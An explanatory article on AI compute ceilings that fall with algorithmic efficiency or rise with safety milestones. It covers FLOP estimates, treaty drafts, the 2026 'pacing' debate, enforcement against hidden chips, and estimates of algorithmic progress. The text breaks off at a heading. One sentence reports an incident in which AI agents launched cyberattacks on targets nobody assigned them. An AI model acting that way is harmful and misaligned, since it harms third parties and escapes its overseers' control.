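# AI compute ceilings that move with algorithmic efficiency or safety milestones

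## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the idea of a ceiling

A compute ceiling is a legal or agreed maximum on the computing power a developer may use to train an AI model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties around such a limit, mostly with the United States and China in mind. In some drafts, the ceiling would fall as better methods produce more capability from the same computing power, or rise once researchers can show that they know how to make stronger models safe and how to check that others follow the rules. Both ideas depend on a few quantities with easily confused names.

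### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that AI chips handle. Totals for large models are written in powers of ten; 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s is the number of operations that a chip or cluster of chips performs per second. A slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for long enough.

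There are two ways to estimate training compute, and they should roughly agree. One starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a rule of thumb, each parameter costs about six operations per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.)

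The other way to calculate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Ten thousand chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each and running at 40% of that speed perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would finish the same job in a little over 17 days.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Developers track its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest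 and harmless, among other things. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The six-operations rule suits pretraining but is a poor fit for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts and a developer may not know beforehand how many attempts it will want. A ceiling has to count operations in both stages, because a developer could easily get around a pretraining-only ceiling by moving operations into reinforcement learning.

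### Getting more from each operation

Two developers can spend the same number of FLOP and end up with very different models, because one has a better network design, cleaner data or a better training recipe. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP, compared with a reference year or method. Effective compute combines it with the raw count:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

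Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and algorithmic efficiency, set at 1 for that year, triples every year (an invented rate that keeps the arithmetic simple). By 2028 efficiency is 9, so the same 10²⁵ FLOP amounts to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Without any new chips, the developer can then train a model that would have taken nine times as many operations with 2026 methods, or match the 2026 model with only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

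Effective compute can't be measured directly. A data centre can log the 10²⁵ operations, but the factor of nine has to be estimated by comparing methods, and people can disagree about the estimate.

### Why governments might cap compute

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of the three for a government to control. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and training a frontier model requires thousands of them, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Algorithms are harder to control because they spread through papers and through engineers who change jobs.

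A developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, but it has to decide on the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips before it starts. A regulator can therefore rule on a planned training run in advance. Afterwards, an inspector can compare the declared compute with what the chips could have done in the time.

Chips that train models can also run them for customers, so a count of chips gives only an upper bound on training compute. For a more precise figure, inspectors need to know what the chips were doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all its workloads, recording the chip-hours each one used and details such as the user, the type of chip and the model involved.

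A ceiling can be the same for everyone and still affect the parties very differently. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, and the leader already trains at that level while the trailing power trains at 2 × 10²⁵. The leader has no headroom (room to grow under the ceiling), while the trailing power can still scale up its training runs fivefold. It is unusual for an arms-control agreement to give the weaker side room to catch up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, let five states keep their weapons and barred the others from acquiring any.

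Even if the trailing power could match the largest permitted training run, the leader might still have better algorithms, more chips for experiments and enough capacity to run many more copies of the finished model. And if the limit is below what the trailing power can already train, that power has no room to scale up either, so the offer gives it nothing.

### What exactly the number limits

The example assumed a ceiling on each training run, which is what "compute ceiling" usually means. This kind of ceiling most directly affects how capable a single model can become. It does not restrict how many runs a developer makes or how much compute the developer uses in the experiments leading up to them.

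A ceiling on a country's total compute would restrict those as well, since it limits the stock of chips or the operations they perform in a year. It is harder to make equal, because the United States has far more AI compute than China. A common national total low enough to bind would require the United States to switch machines off, while an unequal total would write the gap into the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on battleships, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan.

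Since 2022, US export controls have barred sales to China of chips above certain performance levels. Such limits on chip speed make large training runs slower and more expensive, but they do not cap their size, because a buyer can link more of the permitted chips and run them for longer.

Dean and Larsen's own proposal, dated 17 November 2026, limits the share of a company's compute that goes to research into new capabilities. In their illustration, a company uses 66% of its compute for this research without pacing and 20% with pacing, when another 51% goes to serving customers. Such a limit covers experiments that a per-run ceiling misses. But a company that cut its share from 66% to 20% and then expanded its stock of chips to 3.3 times its original size could do as much capabilities research as before. The limit also requires a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield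 (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest robust definition counts everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can put the remaining compute into safety work, but they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

A ceiling also differs from a reporting threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer may still train it but takes on extra duties.

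A fixed ceiling causes two problems, whatever it limits. It permits more capability each year as algorithms improve, and it leaves no way to resume scaling when safety improves. An efficiency-indexed ceiling addresses the first problem by falling as algorithmic efficiency rises, so that the capability it permits stays roughly constant. A milestone-indexed ceiling addresses the second by rising when developers or inspectors have shown a specified advance in safety or verification. One treaty could contain both rules, which would then move the ceiling in opposite directions.

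### The political setting in late 2026

Discussion of slowing AI down spread to the AI companies themselves in the summer of 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter. The list later grew to 1,171 and includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that automated AI research could advance capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. It gives no numerical limit, which would be hard to set because, according to the letter, these tools do not exist yet.

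Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter, and over the weekend of 12 and 13 September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for it. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had mounted cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had, but he argued that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

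His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress"; he gave no figure for the limits when he described this step. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. By 14 September, China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

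Less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments nevertheless established a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official versions, which differ mainly in that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both give the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither passage mentions a limit of any kind. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit as a whole had brought no major breakthroughs and that the next AI talks were due in November. The incident channel does not restrict training, but it could still make a treaty easier to reach, because governments that warn each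 other about incidents get some practice in sharing awkward information.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six AI companies, followed at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. The commitments concern how companies supervise their models, and a company could meet them at any scale of training.

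By mid-November, "pacing" was a popular word without a settled meaning, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warning that policymakers would adopt a flawed version if it stayed undefined. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested "common limits" tied to model performance that month. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

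Amodei's second essay, published the same day, gave specific lengths of time, unlike the first. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters.

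Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks. A waiting period delays the use of a model but, unlike a ceiling, doesn't limit how large the next one may be.

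In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again calls for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions, and that he supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

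Export controls keep the trailing power short of chips, while an equal compute ceiling appeals to that power because it promises room to catch up. The United States could pursue both at once, but China could then approach the ceiling only slowly, with whatever chips it managed to make or buy, and would have less reason to sign an agreement.

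## Ceilings that fall as algorithms improve

An efficiency-indexed ceiling keeps effective compute constant and lets the raw number of operations fall. Let C(t) be the ceiling t years after a treaty takes effect, and E(t) the algorithmic efficiency at that point, with E(0) = 1. The largest permitted run then has an effective compute of C(t) × E(t). To hold that product at its starting value, the parties must set

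C(t) = C(0) / E(t)

If efficiency grows by the same factor g every year, then E(t) = gᵗ and the rule becomes

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

Rearranging the formula gives the number of years a ceiling takes to fall from C(0) to some lower level L:

t = log(C(0) / L) / log g

Estimates of g vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a factor of 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about 6, and the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a far higher figure for matching a capability that someone else has already reached.

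The table starts from a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. For each level, the second column gives the number of H100s (an Nvidia AI chip often used as a yardstick) that would finish the largest permitted run in 90 days at 40% of their rated speed.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Years to reach it, g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | about 3,300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | about 330 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
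| 10²³ | about 33 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 3 or 4 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The bottom row is a natural place to stop because a small company or a university department could afford the chips needed for 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about a week at full rated speed, or 18 days at 40% of that speed. Scher and colleagues priced 16 of these chips at about $500,000 in 2025.

Raising the first ceiling from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ postpones the bottom row by only 2.1 years if g is 3, and by less than seven months if g is 60.

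A wrong estimate of g does more damage because the error compounds. If the treaty cuts the ceiling to a third of its level each year while efficiency grows sixfold, the permitted effective compute doubles every year, and after five years it is 32 times what the parties agreed to. If the treaty cuts the ceiling to a sixth each year while efficiency only triples, the permitted effective compute halves every year and forces developers to train weaker and weaker models.

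### The lowering clauses

A treaty could set a formula like this one, fix a schedule of cuts in advance, or give someone the power to lower the ceiling. None of the four proposals below has a formula or a schedule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), probably made the first prominent case for a falling ceiling. In TIME in March 2023, he argued that the proposed six-month pause was far too weak. He wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and he wanted it lowered over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms. He gave no starting number and did not say who would lower the limit.

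*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes treaty articles with two compute thresholds. States would prohibit all AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers would have to show that they follow safety rules above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. Miotti writes in the summary that both thresholds will need to come down as algorithms and other techniques improve. Under the articles, the parties meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the Moratorium Threshold and recognise that dangerous systems will take less compute over time, but they are not obliged to agree on a cut. An international agency would take over the adjustments once the parties have negotiated its creation.

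Two details of Miotti's draft would cause problems if the ceiling moved. He defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so on a strict reading much of their computing would not count. He also has states prohibit possessing and using systems above the threshold, as well as developing them. Suppose a developer lawfully trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP in the first year. Two years later, at g = 3, the ceiling is 1.1 × 10²³ and the old model is illegal, even though a new model at the ceiling would be slightly more capable. A clause that lowers the ceiling therefore needs to either apply only to new training runs or hold each model to the limit in force at the time of training.

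In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gives an example that caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. It also caps the speed of running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. US companies would register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. An international agency could lower the limit "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms etc.", but again there is no formula or schedule.

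Aguirre counts more operations than is usual. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a method known as distillation, and the small model can appear to have needed very little compute. Under his rule, the small model's total also includes the compute used to train the large one. Otherwise, a developer could train one large model before the ceiling was lowered and then distil it into many small ones that stay below the new limit, a loophole that would widen as the ceiling fell.

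Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose the most detailed scheme. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, must be in a monitored facility. A technical body proposes changes to these thresholds. In an emergency, its head can change them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

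The Machine Intelligence Research Institute deliberately set the prohibition in its example international AI agreement at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 2025 frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, when the sensible thing is to brake. The institute also expected the agreement to take effect one to two years later, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model.

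If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after one to two years would match one of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old methods, a range that includes both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. At g = 6, it would match one of 6 to 36 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than either. The margin below those two models therefore allows for little more than the efficiency gains made while waiting for ratification. After that, the scheme relies mainly on keeping efficiency from growing, by restricting monitored runs to an approved list of methods that excludes new algorithms.

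| Proposal | Prohibited above | Lower lines | Provision for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No number given | None | Limit moves down as algorithms improve; no procedure |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | Safety rules from 10²¹ | Yearly review; later an agency with power to adjust |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP for training; 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running | Registration from 10²⁵ | Agency may lower the limit |
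| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | Approval and monitoring from 10²² | Technical body proposes; emergency changes last 30 days without US and Chinese approval |

If the parties do nothing, an indexed ceiling still falls. All the written drafts leave out the indexing formula, so their ceilings stay fixed until the parties lower them, and each year of deadlock multiplies the permitted effective compute by g.

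### A test on the Claude models of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Until then, outsiders could only guess how much compute most leading models took. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities.

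Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that some of the models took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have bound any of these models, since each could have used at least ten times as much compute, though any above 10²⁵ FLOP would have had to register. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement, would almost certainly have stopped the strongest of them. Anthropic gave only an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a small model could conceivably have stayed under the ceiling, but only by using less than a hundredth of that limit. DeepSeek-R1 had already used four times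 the compute that ceiling allows.

Any exceptions to "most" are probably the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If Nesov is right, Aguirre's ceiling would first bind an Anthropic model in 2027, two years after Aguirre proposed it.

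An index would have made a large difference even over this short period. If Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ had started falling when he published it in March 2025, by December 2026 it would have reached 1.5 × 10²⁶ at g = 3, still too high to affect the models in question, and 4.3 × 10²⁵ at g = 6, low enough to stop some of them. Miotti's ceiling of 10²⁴ would have fallen much further since late 2023, to 3.7 × 10²² at g = 3 and 4.6 × 10²¹ at g = 6. Sixteen H100s at full speed could perform 4.6 × 10²¹ operations in under four days.

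When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it described the law's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, because the higher threshold misses capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

An index would have lowered the threshold by more than this tenfold cut. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since rescinded, also set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Indexed from that date at g = 3, the threshold would have fallen to about 5 × 10²⁴ by June 2026, half of what Anthropic now recommends. At g = 6, it would have fallen below 10²⁴.

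The disclosure is good evidence that a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ would have done little to slow Anthropic in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and cannot see their figures. Anthropic does not obviously gain from the disclosure, since McCandlish conceded that publishing the figure was a competitive disadvantage, and a lower threshold would bring more Claude models under regulation.

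The disclosure also covers the training of finished models but not the experiments that produced the better algorithms. McCandlish still calls compute an important foundation of AI research. A company could therefore need an enormous number of chips to discover a method that lets each training run use little compute.

### The case for indexing

A ceiling on operations is a proxy for a limit on capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but it may be too late by the time anyone can test a model.

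Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability each year as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually (g = 3), a ceiling fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP permits 81 times the original effective compute after four years, even if the parties never agree to loosen it. Parties that chose 10²⁵ because of a particular danger should accept a lower number later for the same reason.

That last step assumes that the parties chose a sensible starting level. If 10²⁵ FLOP was too high or far too low in the first year, an index that holds effective compute constant preserves the mistake. MIRI's team admits that nobody knows where the danger begins, which is a reason to start low but also to expect disputes over each cut.

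Indexing also works less well when efficiency rises in jumps, as it sometimes does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A developer that made a discovery of that size just after a yearly review could exploit it for most of a year before the ceiling caught up. A formula based on last year's average would not help, because that average would not yet include the jump.

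Some advances, such as the new prompting techniques Miotti mentions, get more out of a model without further training, so a training ceiling does not limit them. Lowering the ceiling can compensate for them in future models by making those models weaker to begin with, but it does not affect models that people already have.

These problems are not a reason to prefer a fixed ceiling, which has all of them and also permits more capability as algorithms improve. Even a rough index that lags behind the true rate of improvement permits less than no index would. The more serious difficulty is whether anyone could enforce the lowest ceilings.

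### Hardware too small to watch

Lowering the ceiling increases the number of people who can break it. A violator needs thousands of chips to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP but only a handful to exceed 10²². Scher and colleagues argue that if efficiency keeps tripling, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres will no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

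*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines where enforcement would fail first as the ceiling falls. It divides enforcement into stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips to make sure they reach those sites, and finding hidden chips. Monitoring known sites gets more expensive but remains feasible, since inspectors can ultimately cut the power. Tracking new chips also remains feasible because so few factories make them. Finding hidden chips becomes intractable because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and employ few people who might reveal them.

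Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A violator could reach the same total in 90 days with about 330 chips and a third of a megawatt. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 3.3 megawatts over the same period. Satellites could therefore miss a run at the ceiling even before the ceiling is lowered, and inspectors would have to depend on sales records, power bills, informants and whistleblowers.

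The records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments could presumably do better. But a violator who needs 330 chips would have to hide only a very small fraction of the 4.5 million.

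The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which would also become less effective as algorithms improve. MIRI calculates that a cluster of that size would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, reaching the same capability would take 81 days after two years and nine days after four. If it grows sixfold every year, it would take 20 days after two years and about half a day after four. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably even now.

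Anthropic's disclosure revived the argument. backslashN called it really bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying compute, since frontier models turned out to need less compute than people had assumed. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He estimates that new methods in 2026 give about three times the effective compute, so matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

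If training a dangerous model initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula implies that 10²² FLOP would be enough after roughly 8.4 years at g = 3, 5.1 years at g = 6 and 2.2 years at g = 60. These figures assume that the gains carry over to very small training runs, which is far from certain.

The small-hardware objection is correct that small clusters will eventually be able to train dangerous models, but it applies just as much to a fixed ceiling. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model whether or not the legal limit moves. A limit that stays at 10²⁵ FLOP leaves the small cluster legal, while a falling limit makes it illegal, though perhaps undiscovered. The lower limit still binds the large companies that train in the open, which have the best researchers and the most chips.

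One answer to the objection is that lowering the ceiling provides time. At g = 3, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁵ stays above 10²² for 6.3 years, which might be enough to make progress on safety or build better monitoring. At g = 60, it stays above 10²² for only 20 months, less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

Chip tracking could lengthen this period. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden stock could then not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed. But their analysis covers only specialised AI chips. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which a violator would turn to when the ceiling is at its lowest.

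The other answer is to slow the ceiling's fall. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms because, they argue, limiting only compute lets capabilities grow through the algorithms instead. They want to bring g in the formula close to 1, so that the ceiling would hardly need to move. Even if g fell only from 3 to 1.5, the ceiling would take 17 years instead of 6.3 to fall from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP.

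## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

An efficiency-indexed ceiling needs a value for g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. After two years, a treaty that used 3 would have divided its ceiling by 9, and one that used 60 would have divided it by 3,600. If both ceilings started at 10²⁵ FLOP, the first treaty would still allow a 90-day run on about 360 H100s, while a single H100 could reach the second treaty's limit in 80 days.

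The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure efficiency indirectly. They estimate how capable a model is and how much compute it took, then attribute to algorithms any improvement that the extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. Any error in measuring capability or compute therefore affects the efficiency estimate. The estimate also includes improvements in training data, which most people would not consider part of an algorithm.

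### Fitting curves to past models

The figure of 3 a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

loss = L₀ + p/Nᵅ + q/Dᵝ

L₀ is the loss that no model can get below, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and token count for more every year, and looked for the yearly growth that best fitted hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023.

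Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so savings in model size (N) and training text (D) multiply. If better methods reach the same loss with a model two-thirds the size and half as much text, compute falls to a third. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Ho, gives that factor a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 with updated data. Ho concedes that his formula depends only on the date, as if every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower because of this.

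For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and another group of colleagues replaced loss with benchmark scores. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the group first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability a model gains from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

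The estimate of k is the weak point. It required models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, and the group had enough data on only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

When the group instead tracked the models with the best recipes, rather than the most capable models, its central estimate rose from 6 to 9. This estimate is more useful for a treaty, because a developer at the ceiling cannot add compute and will use the most efficient recipe it can find.

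### Comparing models with equal scores

A simpler method is to choose a score and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential early network, fell by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

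The measured improvement depends heavily on the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an early model can reach an easy score with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. To reach a hard score, the same model might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all of the improvement. Hernandez and Brown accepted that the efficiency factor can become astronomical and lose much of its meaning for abilities that older methods lacked, which are the kind a compute ceiling is meant to keep out.

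The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher's forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks and fitted a separate line for each level of capability. The rates ran from about 2 a year at one level to 30,000 at the level just below it. Their average, weighted by how much Scher trusted each line, is 57, which he rounds to 60, but their median is 16. His overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

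Such a line can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after xAI's Grok 3 and reached the same level, apparently with far less compute. xAI had probably trained less efficiently, since algorithms don't improve that much in a week. When a critic suspected that Grok 3 and another very large model were driving the results, Scher removed both. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

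Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. It is the relevant rate if a treaty is meant to stop more developers from building models as strong as today's best. Scher's figures are probably too high for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a stronger model than exists now, because developers would have no leader to copy.

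### Removing one innovation at a time

Both methods rely on whatever models companies released. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran controlled experiments instead. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

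Multiplying the savings from each change gave a predicted total gain of 21.7-fold over an LSTM, a kind of network common before the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9-fold. An agency therefore couldn't calculate an index by multiplying the savings reported in new papers.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a less than 100-fold efficiency gain in small models, even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested. The 2024 work by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

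The NanoGPT speedrun provides a similar public record. Hobbyists and researchers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, and they document every winning entry. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used this record and earlier replications of the same model to estimate that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. Including gains from better data and better use of it raises the estimate to about 2.2.

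Data may matter more in large commercial models. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that most of the measured progress could come from better data, on which AI companies spend billions of dollars. Gundlach is more sceptical of this, except for specialised benchmarks, and thinks much of the gain came from making better use of data. If Ho is right, MIRI's plan to slow g by restricting research into algorithms would also have to restrict work on training data.

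### Gains that appear only in large runs

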